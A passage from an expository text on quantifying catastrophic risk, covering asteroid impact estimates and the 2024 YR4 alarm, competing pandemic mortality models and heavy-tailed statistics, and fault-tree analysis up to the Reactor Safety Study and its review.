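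In *Harris on Terrorism and Asteroid Risks*, Harris, an astronomer who worked on the 2003 report, gives the report's total as about 1,300 deaths a year. Chapman's total is lower, probably because he cut the estimated tsunami deaths by 90 percent, reasoning that only about 10 percent of people in a flooded zone have died in past tsunamis. Harris counted about 1,000 deaths a year from international terrorism between 1997 and 2004, and concluded that an insurer should charge about the same premium for either risk. But an insurer would probably pay out a little every year for terrorism, whereas after a large enough impact no insurer would be left to pay claims.

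### The 2010 table and the missing row

The 2010 report placed its 91 deaths a year in a table of other causes of death worldwide. Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes* lists several of the entries:

| Cause | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Shark attacks | 3 to 7 |
| Asteroids | 91 |
| Firearms accidents | 2,500 |
| Earthquakes | 36,000 |
| Malaria | 1 million |
| Traffic accidents | 1.2 million |
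| Air pollution | 2 million |
| HIV/AIDS | 2.1 million |
| Tobacco | 5 million |

A draft of the table also had a row for climate change, with the World Health Organization's estimate of 150,000 deaths a year, but the steering committee removed it. Mark Boslough, a member of one of the report's panels, objected in a published dissent, *Minority Opinion* (2010). According to him, the committee considered the figure irrelevant to asteroids and feared that a debate about climate change would distract from them. A note under the published table gives another reason, that the committee did not think a reliable estimate was available.

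Boslough replied that a report should not leave out data to avoid controversy, and that climate change was more relevant than anything else in the table. About half of the estimated 91 deaths came from impacts large enough to have global effects, and those deaths would result mainly from a sudden change in climate. Asteroid impacts and climate change could also both affect everyone on Earth, regardless of how they lived, and people could act to prevent either.

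He then compared the chances of a global catastrophe by 2100. About 30 asteroids at least 1.5 kilometres wide remained undiscovered, and if one that size were enough to cause a catastrophe, he put the chance at 0.0005 percent. If the world were similarly sensitive to warming, so that 4°C was enough, he put the chance at more than 20 percent, or 40,000 times as high. He considered 3 kilometres and 8°C more realistic thresholds. Harris reported that astronomers had already found every near-Earth asteroid wider than 3 kilometres, so Boslough put the chance of an asteroid catastrophe at zero. He put the chance of a climate catastrophe at 2 percent and called it "infinitely more probable".

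Boslough had the stronger argument about relevance. The committee's doubts about reliability also apply to its own figure, since about half of the 91 deaths depend on a guess about how much cooling civilisation could survive. But Boslough's comparison has flaws too. The zero leaves out long-period comets, which still pose a small threat, so "infinitely" is wrong. His climate percentages depend on which temperature counts as a catastrophe. The two annual figures measure different things, because the 150,000 deaths exclude any future climate catastrophe, while about half of the asteroid figure comes from a future catastrophe. Boslough acknowledged the omission and called the 150,000 a lower bound.

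### Five million simulated asteroids

*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) gives a new estimate of how often asteroids wider than about 140 metres hit the Earth. Six undergraduates did the calculation as a semester project. They generated five million simulated asteroids from a population model and followed each one for 150 years with a NASA orbit calculator, and three hit the Earth.

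Three impacts among five million asteroids over 150 years give each asteroid a chance of 4 in a billion per year. To turn this into a rate for the real population, they needed to know how many asteroids exist. Astronomers had found 10,502 by mid-2023, and three studies put the share already found at 38, 47 and 55 percent. The average, about 46 percent, implies 22,800 asteroids in all. The impact rate is then:

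22,800 × 4 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or about one impact in 11,000 years

Nugent and colleagues acknowledge that three is a small number of impacts. Two would have given a rate of 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ a year and four would have given 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, but even that range is too narrow. The standard 95 percent interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the rate between one impact in 53,000 years and one in 3,700. At the lower rate in *NEOMOD 3*, the students would have seen about 1.5 impacts on average, and three or more about one time in five. The two estimates are therefore compatible, but the NEOMOD figure is probably better.

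Most estimates since the 1950s have ranged from about one impact every 100,000 years to one every 10,000 years, even though astronomers have found thousands more asteroids since then. Nugent and colleagues take this as a sign that undiscovered asteroids have much the same kinds of orbit as the known ones. They are less sure about long-period comets and about objects from other solar systems, of which astronomers knew only two at the time of writing.

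They then compared the risk with everyday dangers. The chance of an impact somewhere on Earth during a 71-year lifetime is about 1 in 155, far above an American's lifetime chance of being struck by lightning, about 1 in 16,000. But the impact figure covers the whole planet, while the lightning figure is for one person. A person is less likely to be killed by an asteroid than an American is by lightning. At 91 deaths a year among seven billion people, the annual chance of being killed by an asteroid is about 1 in 77 million per person, compared with about 1 in 12 million for an American being killed by lightning.

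Nugent and colleagues made this choice openly. Chapman and Morrison had already compared a person's chances of dying from various causes in a 1994 paper. The new study was for people who wanted to know whether they might live to see an impact, which millions would watch on video even if nobody died. That question is reasonable, but the answer doesn't measure how much danger anyone is in, and someone who saw only the headline about lightning could easily think it did.

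Nugent and colleagues did not give a single average death toll for asteroid impacts. A 150-metre asteroid that falls in the ocean might kill nobody, while one wider than ten kilometres might kill everyone. Small asteroids are far more common, and they warn that averaging should not hide the global effects of the largest. Their chart therefore shows the whole range of outcomes, from no deaths to extinction.

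### One asteroid with a date

On 27 December 2024 the ATLAS telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid that seemed to have a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was about 60 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. Asteroids of about that size hit the Earth less than once in a thousand years on average, but that average mattered much less now that astronomers had this asteroid's orbit to study.

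| Date of estimate | Chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 | Chance of hitting the Moon in 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 1.2% | |
| 7 February 2025 | 2.3% | |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | |
| 19 February 2025 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 20 February 2025 | 0.28% | 1% |
| Late February 2025 | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| After observations in May 2025 | Ruled out | 4.3% |
| After observations in February 2026 | Ruled out | Ruled out |

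The first two figures come from The Washington Times (2025), and the other 2025 figures for the Earth come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). The European Space Agency's own estimate of the impact probability peaked at 2.8 percent and had fallen to 0.001 percent by 25 February.

The peak of 3.1 percent was the highest impact probability NASA had recorded for an asteroid of this size or larger. The most likely death toll was zero, but if a hit would kill 14,000 people, the average for a repeat of the Tunguska impact, expected deaths at that peak were about 430, all on one day in 2032.

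ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains that a probability often rises in this way before it drops to zero. If the asteroid is equally likely to cross the Earth's path at any point along a line 80 Earth-widths long, and the Earth is somewhere on that line, the chance of an impact is 1 in 80. If better observations shorten the line to 32 widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 1 in 32. When the next observations shorten the line again, it will probably no longer include the Earth.

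A year later, astronomers also ruled out an impact with the Moon. The asteroid was by then too faint for any telescope on the ground, but the James Webb Space Telescope observed it on 18 and 26 February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the asteroid's position during the 2032 flyby as a distance along a line through space. The asteroid would hit the Moon if this distance were between 257,870 and 260,500 km. The team's earlier estimate was 269,000 km, with a standard error of 23,000 km, which gives about a 4 percent chance of impact, assuming a bell curve. The new estimate was 280,610 km, with a standard error of 720 km, which is about 28 standard errors from the nearest distance that would produce an impact.

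NASA (2026) now expects the asteroid to pass about 21,200 km above the Moon's surface, and attributes the change to better knowledge of the orbit rather than a shift in the orbit itself. De Wit and colleagues also ruled out any impact on the Earth over the next hundred years, including a slight possibility in 2047 that earlier observations had left open. Deen and Lam (2026), in *2024 YR4*, searched images from 2016 and found what were probably earlier sightings of the asteroid. From these they calculated that it would miss the Moon's centre by about 22,000 km, which is within the margin of error of the Webb result.

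The estimate of 3.1 percent was not necessarily a mistake. The estimated chance of impact for Apophis, an asteroid about 375 metres wide, reached almost 3 percent in late 2004 before astronomers ruled out that impact too, according to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026). If both estimates were right, the chance that both asteroids would miss was about 94 percent. By contrast, an astronomer did make a mistake in 1998, announcing that the asteroid 1997 XF11 would pass very close to the Earth in 2028, with a chance of impact as high as 0.1 percent. Chapman reports that the observations already available, correctly analysed, put the chance at about 1 in 10⁴².

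The long-run average is still the best estimate of the risk from asteroids nobody has found. New telescopes should soon find many more as small as 2024 YR4, and de Wit and colleagues expect these asteroids to fade from view quickly, often before astronomers can rule out an impact. There will probably be more alarms like this one, and some may last for years.

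## Pandemics: estimating a risk from a few extreme events

Pandemics fall between road accidents and asteroid impacts in how well past deaths can be used to estimate the risk. Records of epidemics go back about 2,500 years, but a handful of events account for most of the recorded deaths. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. Half of them killed fewer than 76,000 people each. The Black Death, the sixth-century Plague of Justinian and the 1918 influenza together caused nearly three-quarters of all the deaths.

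A recorded average therefore depends heavily on which epidemics it includes. Cirillo and Taleb also rescale each toll to today's population, which brings the total for the 72 epidemics to about 6.1 billion deaths, or 2.5 million a year. Without the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian, the average falls to about 500,000 a year. It is reasonable to leave those two out, since antibiotics have made plague much less of a threat, or to keep them in, since some other disease might be as deadly. *Cost-effectiveness of epidemic/pandemic preparedness*, an online analysis, starts the count in 1500, after the Black Death, and gets 1.6 million deaths a year at today's population.

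The rate of large pandemics may have changed. Medicine has improved greatly since 1500, but people now travel much faster and live in much larger cities. A record going back centuries includes more large pandemics, but they occurred under conditions that no longer exist. Using only recent data avoids this problem but may leave no large pandemics to count.

### Scaling up from past influenza

*Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017) estimates expected deaths from influenza pandemics alone. Six pandemics since the 1700s each killed between 0.03 and 0.08 percent of the world's population, equivalent to 2 to 6 million people in 2017. The 1918 pandemic killed at least 20 million of the 1.83 billion people then alive, or 1.1 percent. Fan and colleagues suspect that the true share was much higher, because 14 million of those deaths were in India, which had only 18 percent of the world's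 people.

They estimated that moderate pandemics kill an average of 0.05 people per 10,000 each year and severe ones 0.93. With about 7.35 billion people in 2015, this gives:

(0.05 + 0.93)/10,000 × 7,350,000,000 ≈ 720,000 deaths a year

Severe pandemics supply about 95 percent of the total, although Fan and colleagues classify only the 1918 pandemic as severe. One event cannot show how quickly pandemics become rarer as they become deadlier, so they also used results from a model built for the insurance industry. It put the yearly chance of a pandemic on the scale of 1918 at between 0.5 and 1 percent. They then fitted a curve for the chance r(s) that a pandemic kills more than s people per 10,000:

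r(s) = (1 + 3ms)^(−4/3)

Here 1/m is the average number of deaths per 10,000 people a year. The tail exponent is 4/3, so the average is finite, but very large pandemics still contribute a lot to it. An earlier study estimated that a pandemic like that of 1918 would have killed 21 to 33 million people in 2015. One such pandemic every 100 to 200 years would average between 105,000 and 330,000 deaths a year, less than half of the 720,000. Most of the rest has to come from severe pandemics of other sizes, including some worse than any influenza on record, and the estimate for those depends on the curve.

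Fan and colleagues call their estimates relatively crude and their assumptions probably conservative. Their main conclusion, that rare and severe pandemics cause most of the expected deaths, would hold even if the total were far off. The total is harder to trust because it depends on one historical disaster and on another group's model.

### Four centuries of epidemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a long historical record without assuming that epidemics had always occurred at the same rate. They took the relative sizes of epidemics from several centuries, but the number per year from only the most recent twenty years. This works if the mix of small and large epidemics has stayed the same even though their frequency has changed.

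They based the sizes on 395 epidemics of all kinds from 1600 to 1945. They knew the death toll and duration of 182, and most of the others were probably small. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and drugs had cut many of them short, and HIV/AIDS because it had not ended. They measured each epidemic by its intensity, the deaths per thousand people in the world per year. The 1918 influenza, with an estimated 32 million deaths over three years, had an intensity of 5.7.

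The chance that an epidemic has an intensity of at least i is, by their fitted curve:

H(i) = 0.38 × [1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001)/0.0113]^(−1/1.40)

The 0.38 is the share of epidemics intense enough to be included in the fit. For i = 5.7, the formula gives 0.0035, so about one epidemic in 285 is as intense as the 1918 influenza. According to *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2022), seven of the last twenty years in the data had a detectable epidemic. Multiplying 0.0035 by 7/20 gives 0.0012 a year, or about one such epidemic in 800 years. Marani and colleagues' corrected figure is 877 years, with a 95 percent range of 730 to 1,081.

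Marani and colleagues originally put it at 400 years. In March 2023, the journal published revised figures in *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023).

| Estimate | As first published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Return period of an epidemic as intense as 1918's, at the rate of epidemics around 1918 | 91 years | 181 years |
| The same, at the rate of 2000 to 2019 | 400 years | 877 years |
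| Return period of an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 | 59 years | 129 years |
| Return period of an epidemic eight times as intense as COVID-19 | 209 years | 523 years |
| Chance of an epidemic that intense within 100 years | 38% | 17% |
| The same, if new epidemics became three times as frequent | 76% | 44% |

The 38 percent figure is still repeated, and even the corrected article prints it in a summary box near the top. The box also describes it as the chance of living through a pandemic similar to COVID-19, but the calculation was for one eight times as intense. Marani and colleagues thought COVID-19 might have been roughly that bad without lockdowns and other controls. For a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 actually was, the corrected return period of 129 years implies a 54 percent chance within a century.

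The corrected figures also depend heavily on the rate of new epidemics. Since 1600, the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as 1918's has varied between 0.11 and 0.89 percent, and it is now at the bottom of that range. Glennerster and colleagues attribute the low rate partly to antibiotics and better hospitals, but warn that climate change may raise it by bringing people into contact with more animal viruses. If new epidemics became three times as frequent, the return period would fall from 877 years to 292.

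### Where to cut off the tail

Marani and colleagues did not calculate expected deaths from their curve. Its tail exponent is about 0.71 (1 divided by 1.40), so the average death rate it implies is infinite unless the analyst sets a maximum. Glennerster and colleagues needed an average to work out how much the world should spend on vaccine factories. They set the maximum at 17.8 deaths per thousand people per year, based on the highest credible estimate of deaths in the 1918 pandemic, 100 million. They also tried half and twice that maximum, and no limit short of human extinction.

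The choice greatly affects the estimate. For a population of 7.8 billion, counting one year of deaths for each epidemic, their formula gives the following averages.

| Worst epidemic allowed, in deaths per thousand people per year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| 8.9 | About 190,000 |
| 17.8 | About 240,000 |
| 35.6 | About 300,000 |
| 1,000 (everyone) | About 840,000 |

Raising the limit from 17.8 to 1,000 multiplies the estimate by three and a half, even though the epidemic data are the same. Glennerster and colleagues call their limit of 17.8 conservative, meaning that it probably makes the estimate too low. It also rests on the same assumption as the old flood levees, that nothing will be worse than the worst event so far. But removing the limit means relying on a curve fitted to epidemics that killed at most a percent or two of humanity to describe one that kills half.

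### A hundred thousand versions of next year

Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, simulated epidemics instead of fitting a curve to past ones. Insurers use similar models for hurricanes and earthquakes. The team simulated the coming year 100,000 times and counted the deaths from every influenza or coronavirus epidemic that began in each simulated year. They simulated Ebola and similar diseases separately.

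The technical annex to Disease Control Priorities' *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response* describes simulated epidemics that each start with one infected person somewhere in the world. Every simulated day, people infect others nearby, commute to neighbouring districts or board planes. Those infected either recover or die. How quickly a country responds depends on how well prepared it is, and vaccines may arrive after some months. The epidemic ends when transmission stops.

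Before each run, the computer draws the disease's characteristics at random from ranges based on past outbreaks. For influenza, each patient infects between 1 and 3 others at the start of the outbreak, most often about 2, and between 0.017 and 29 percent of patients die. Madhav and colleagues used the frequency of past epidemics, or the gaps between them, to estimate how often new ones begin, and relied on expert judgment where the data were poor.

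In the simulations, respiratory epidemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year (1.6 million from influenza and 890,000 from coronaviruses), although hardly any year has a death toll close to that average. Ebola and similar diseases add only 26,000 deaths a year on average.

| Yearly chance of a respiratory epidemic at least this deadly | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,400 |
| 5% | 5.6 million |
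| 2% | 35 million |
| 1% | 68 million |
| 0.5% | 110 million |
| 0.1% | 220 million |

In nine years out of ten, no epidemic begins that will kill more than about 1,400 people. Deaths jump from 1,400 to 5.6 million between the first two rows because most outbreaks die out quickly, while those that escape control can spread around the world. About half of the simulated epidemics kill 120 people on average and together account for 0.003 percent of the deaths, while the 1.4 percent that kill more than 50 million people account for 68 percent.

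A 30-year record would have about a two-in-three chance of including no epidemic that deadly. The average from such a record would be about 800,000 deaths a year, a third of the true figure in the simulation. In a summary for the Center for Global Development, Madhav and colleagues say that estimates without these extreme events have "a massive blind spot".

One graph shows weekly deaths from two imaginary diseases over about seven years. The first is endemic, or always present, and its deaths rise and fall in a regular pattern. The second is a pandemic disease that causes all its deaths in a single spike lasting about a year. On average, the two diseases kill similar numbers of people per year. An analyst who saw only three of the seven years would get a fairly good average for the endemic disease, but their estimate for the pandemic disease could be anywhere from zero to more than twice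 the true figure.

Endemic infections of the lungs and airways kill about 2.4 million people every year, close to the simulated average of 2.5 million a year for respiratory epidemics. But most of the epidemic deaths would come in a few years per century.

### How likely is another COVID-19?

Madhav and colleagues put the yearly chance of an epidemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at 2 to 3 percent, or one every 33 to 50 years on average rather than once in a century. If the risk stays constant, the chance of another within 25 years is between 40 and 53 percent. Marani and colleagues estimate a return period of 129 years, which implies a chance of only about 18 percent over the same 25 years.

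Part of the difference comes from how each team counts deaths. Marani and colleagues used reported deaths, about 2.5 million a year. But the World Health Organization estimated 14.8 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected without the pandemic) in 2020 and 2021, which is 2.7 times the reported count. With that figure, COVID-19's intensity would be about 0.95 instead of 0.33, and their curve would give a return period of about 270 years, making the disagreement with the simulations even wider.

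The 2 to 3 percent is also hard to match to a death toll. Madhav and colleagues present it alongside the 6.5 million COVID-19 deaths reported by the end of 2022, but their simulations give a 4.5 percent yearly chance of more than 8 million deaths and a 2.6 percent chance of at least 25 million. A chance of 2 to 3 percent therefore corresponds to a toll of roughly 20 to 35 million. The exceedance probabilities are a better source than the comparison with COVID-19 for the chance of a particular number of deaths.

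The label "another 1918" is also ambiguous. By Marani and colleagues' figures, the 1918 influenza killed about 1.7 percent of humanity, which would be about 130 million people today. Fan and colleagues use the label for a pandemic that would kill 21 to 33 million.

| | Fan and colleagues | Marani and colleagues, corrected | Madhav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases | Influenza | All epidemics that had ended without vaccines or effective drugs | Influenza and coronaviruses |
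| Main evidence | Past pandemics and an insurance model | Sizes from 1600 to 1945, frequency from 2000 to 2019 | Simulations based on past outbreaks |
| Expected deaths a year | 720,000 | About 240,000 to 840,000, depending on the limit (from Glennerster and colleagues' formula) | 2.5 million |
| Yearly chance of a pandemic like that of 1918 | 0.5 to 1%, for 21 to 33 million deaths | 0.11%, for the same intensity as in 1918 | 0.3 to 0.5%, for 110 to 150 million deaths |
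| Yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 | No separate estimate | 0.8% | 2 to 3% |

The range of diseases explains little of the gap in expected deaths, because influenza alone causes 1.6 million a year in the simulations, more than twice Fan and colleagues' figure. The bigger disagreement is whether the risk is rising or falling. Marani and colleagues found few epidemics between 2000 and 2019 and concluded that the present rate is low. Madhav and colleagues cite evidence that outbreaks of animal viruses in humans are becoming more frequent and more severe, and think the risk over the next few decades is probably higher than their constant rate implies. Both findings about the past could be right if more viruses are reaching people but doctors are stopping most of them early.

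The methods also disagree about the largest pandemics. On Marani and colleagues' curve, a pandemic three times as intense is only about twice as rare. On Fan and colleagues' curve, a pandemic three times as deadly is about four times as rare, and about nine times as rare among the largest simulated ones. The simulations produce many more pandemics that kill tens of millions, but the frequency of larger ones falls much faster. One likely reason is that the programmers had to choose limits for the simulations, such as a maximum of 3 new infections per influenza patient, whereas a fitted power law has no upper limit unless someone sets one.

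Madhav and colleagues acknowledge that they know little about extremely deadly pandemics. Governments might impose controls so strict that fewer people would die than in the simulation, or society might collapse and many more would die. The researchers give no margin of error for the 2.5 million figure because the one they could calculate would measure only the randomness of the simulation's draws and would look far too precise. Outsiders cannot fully rerun the simulations because most of the code and data belong to Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that has employed most of the team.

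It seems fair to estimate that pandemics kill between a few hundred thousand and a few million people a year on average. That could be more or less than the number killed in road crashes, which is about 1.2 million a year. Even the low end of the range is too high to justify treating pandemics as a minor hazard after a few quiet years.

### Epidemics and car accidents

Cirillo and Taleb make the stronger claim that "one cannot compare fatalities" from infectious diseases with those from car accidents, heart attacks or falls from ladders. They argue that accident deaths are thin-tailed, while epidemic deaths are so heavy-tailed that the recorded average of 4.9 million deaths per epidemic is meaningless as a guide to the true average.

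They tested this by going through the 72 epidemics in order and dividing the largest toll so far by the total so far. If the true average is finite, this ratio should shrink towards zero as the record grows, but it did not. At the end of the record, the Black Death still made up 39 percent of all deaths. The estimated tail exponent was about 0.6, and any value below 1 implies an infinite average. The estimate stayed below 1 when they randomly changed every death toll by up to 20 percent and when they removed up to seven epidemics at random.

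The true average must still be finite, but Cirillo and Taleb don't simply cut the curve off at the world's population. They first stretch the death tolls onto a scale with no upper limit, using the formula:

z = L − H × ln[(H − y)/(H − L)]

Here y is the real toll, L is the smallest toll that counts and H is the world's population, 7.7 billion. The formula barely changes tolls like those of recorded epidemics. If L is negligible, 150 million becomes about 152 million. But it stretches larger tolls much further. A toll of 3.85 billion, half of humanity, becomes 5.3 billion, 7.6 billion becomes 33 billion, and the death of everyone becomes infinity. Because the stretched tolls have no upper limit, the method can fit a power law to them and then convert the result back to real deaths. The average is now finite because every real toll lies between L and H.

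The result is called the shadow mean because it is not directly visible in the data. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, it is 20.1 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. When smaller epidemics are included, it is 7 million, compared with 4.9 million. These are deaths per epidemic, so comparing them with yearly deaths from car accidents requires an estimate of how often epidemics occur.

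The shadow mean still depends on the assumed maximum death toll. Cirillo and Taleb reasonably use the whole population, since it is the only limit that nobody can dispute, but this extends the curve to tolls more than fifty times that of the Black Death, the largest on their list. If no epidemic could kill more than a tenth of humanity, the shadow mean would fall by about 60 percent.

*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal curve, which always has a finite average, fits them well. A power law adequately described only the 21 largest, those with more than about 350,000 deaths. Its exponent also kept rising as Corral raised the minimum size, which should not happen if the tail follows a single power law. Corral then generated 72 artificial epidemics from the log-normal curve and ordered them so that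 their size ranks matched the historical sequence. The ratio of the largest toll to the total behaved almost exactly as it had in the real data. Because the artificial epidemics came from a curve with a finite average, the ratio's failure to settle down does not prove that the average is infinite.

Corral's result weakens the argument about infinite averages, but it is not reassuring. The log-normal curve is also heavy-tailed, and with Corral's fitted values its average is about 25 million deaths per epidemic, five times the recorded figure. More than half of that average comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist. Without them, the average is still about 11 million, higher than Cirillo and Taleb's 7 million.

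Their claim is therefore still useful as a warning about recorded averages. On either curve, the deaths counted so far can't substitute for expected deaths. People made this mistake in early 2020 when they compared the coronavirus with influenza.

The claim goes too far if it rules out all comparison. A government with one health budget can sensibly compare an estimate of 2.5 million expected deaths from epidemics with a count of 2.4 million from endemic infections, as long as it knows that the estimate is uncertain by a factor of several and that the epidemic deaths would come in rare, enormous events. Cirillo and Taleb estimate a finite average, though they also say that officials should never rely on the average result of a disease-spread model when guarding against extreme outcomes. Madhav and colleagues run such a model with thousands of different assumptions about the disease and publish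 the whole range of results. This answers much of the objection but not all of it, because the ranges they choose for those assumptions still limit how heavy the simulated tail can be.

### Epidemics the models leave out

Madhav and colleagues describe their estimate of 2.5 million as a lower bound because it leaves out many sources of deaths. The simulations do not cover bacteria, including antibiotic-resistant ones, or mosquito-borne diseases such as dengue. They also omit pathogens still unknown to science, as HIV once was. They stop counting deaths once a pandemic disease becomes endemic, as COVID-19 did.

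The most important omissions for an unprecedented catastrophe are laboratory accidents and deliberate release. Madhav and colleagues leave them out because modelling them would require information about particular laboratories' safety practices and terrorist groups' abilities and strategies. They say the same framework could include both, but a history of natural outbreaks would provide little of that information.

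Marani and colleagues' method could not estimate the risk of a deliberate pandemic either. It assumes that the ratio of large epidemics to small ones is the same as it was between 1600 and 1945. An attacker could choose an unusually deadly or contagious virus, or alter one, and release it in several cities at once, so the sizes of such attacks need not follow the historical pattern. Their frequency would depend on how many people had the skill and the intention to carry them out, which could change within a few years.

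Suppose, for illustration, that an engineered pandemic has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each year and would kill 500 million people. It would add 500,000 expected deaths a year, a fifth of Madhav and colleagues' total. At a chance of 1 in 10,000, it would add 50,000. Twenty years without such a pandemic are almost equally likely at either probability, so an analyst has to estimate the chance of each step that would lead to a release, or ask specialists for a probability, as forecasters have done for pandemics that AI might help someone cause.

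## Building an estimate from causes, and allowing for errors in the model

Meltdowns and nuclear wars are too rare for analysts to estimate their probability by counting past cases, but analysts can still estimate the chance of each step that would lead to one. Engineers developed this method for missiles and nuclear reactors. Reactors offer the best test of it because analysts published their figures before the most famous accidents. The method can produce a sensible estimate for an event that has never happened, but it easily misses failures that share a cause, and the chance of a mistake in the calculation can be far larger than the calculated probability of the event.

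### Fault trees and event trees

The estimate that the dam in the valley had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year came from how often similar dams had failed. Suppose instead that the dam is the first of its kind. Its gates, motors and generators are still ordinary equipment, and engineers know how often those break down.

An event tree starts with a trigger, such as a flood, and follows what could happen next. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. If several things must all go wrong to produce the failure, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them would be enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate as long as they are small.

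Say that an extreme flood reaches the dam in one year out of 20, and the gates must then open to let the water through. They will stay shut if the mechanism jams (a chance of 0.003), or if the mains supply and the backup generator both fail (0.1 and 0.02 during a storm). The fault tree for the gates gives:

0.003 + (0.1 × 0.02) = 0.005

If the gates stay shut, water flows over the top of the dam, and the dam collapses in four out of ten such cases. The event tree therefore has four outcomes.

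| Outcome in a given year | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No extreme flood | 1 − 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Flood, and the gates open | 0.05 × 0.995 | 0.04975 |
| Flood, the gates stay shut, and the dam holds | 0.05 × 0.005 × 0.6 | 0.00015 |
| Flood, the gates stay shut, and the dam collapses | 0.05 × 0.005 × 0.4 | 0.0001 |

The chance of collapse is 1 in 10,000 a year. With 20,000 people below the dam, that means two expected deaths a year.

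### When failures share a cause

Multiplying 0.1 by 0.02 assumes that the mains supply and the generator fail independently. Suppose both run through the same basement, and one extreme flood in 20 fills it with water. The chance that the gates stay shut then rises from 0.005 to about 0.055, and the chance of collapse to about 1 in 900 a year. Expected deaths rise from 2 to 22, although every figure in the original calculation was correct. A second generator in the same basement would lower the risk by only about 3 percent.

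A dispute over reactors in the late 1960s shows how large this error can be. A reactor must shut down quickly when something goes wrong, such as a loss of its water supply. The manufacturer General Electric put the chance of such an event occurring without a shutdown at less than 1 in 400 trillion (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, thought shutdown systems failed about once in 1,000 attempts. A figure as small as General Electric's can only come from multiplying many small probabilities. At a reactor in West Germany, a single manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays, and adding more relays with the same defect would not have helped.

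### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the overall risk from reactor accidents. About 60 people worked on the project over three years. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the regulation of reactors in 1975, published the results that year as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400.

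Rasmussen's team estimated a 1 in 20,000 chance per year that a reactor's core would melt. American reactors of this type had run for only about 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without a meltdown. By the rule of three, that record could show only that the chance was below about 1 in 67 a year, so the evidence for the much lower estimate had to come from the fault trees.

The team then modeled 140,000 combinations of possible radioactive releases, weather records and census data. They expected most meltdowns to kill nobody, because the containment building would hold back much of the radioactivity or the wind would carry it away from people. The summary compared other disasters with the results for the 100 reactors that the country expected to have by about 1980.

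| Event in the United States | Average interval between events with 100 or more deaths | Average interval between events with 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane crash | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| Fire | 7 years | 200 years |
| Hurricane | 5 years | 25 years |
| Earthquake | 20 years | 50 years |
| Meteorite impact | 100,000 years | 1,000,000 years |
| Accident at one of 100 reactors | 100,000 years | 1,000,000 years |

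A thousand deaths from a reactor accident were thus no more likely than a thousand deaths from a meteorite. Another table put a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles.

This presentation was better than a bare annual average, because it showed how likely disasters of different sizes were. But like Wilson's list of one-in-a-million risks four years later, it mixed figures based largely on historical records, such as those for hurricanes, with figures from a model, such as those for reactors. The comparison also counted only people who would die soon after an accident. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, the team predicted fewer than ten early deaths but 170 extra cancers a year, or about 5,000 if that rate lasted 30 years. The summary reported the cancers, but compared them with the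 17,000 that the same population would get each year anyway.

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Criticism of the study led the regulator to appoint a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of the method and called the study a substantial advance. They could not tell whether its estimate of the probability of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain that the margin of error given by Rasmussen's team, a factor of five in either direction, was too narrow.

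There were reasons to expect errors in both directions. The team had too little data on some kinds of failure, had used some faulty statistics, and had not dealt adequately with shared causes such as fires and earthquakes. But it had also made little allowance for operators improvising in an emergency. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could add up so many known and unknown sequences of failures and still be confident that the total lay far below the limit set by experience.

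The reviewers criticized the summary most harshly, saying it had a "soothing tone" and described the report poorly. In January 1979 the regulator's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary. The commission also said it no longer considered the study's figure for the overall risk of a reactor accident reliable.

The electricity industry was less worried. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which draws on earlier critiques from the industry's research institute, argues that the study probably overstated the risk and at worst understated it by a factor of less than four. That would put the chance of a meltdown at no more than about 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year.

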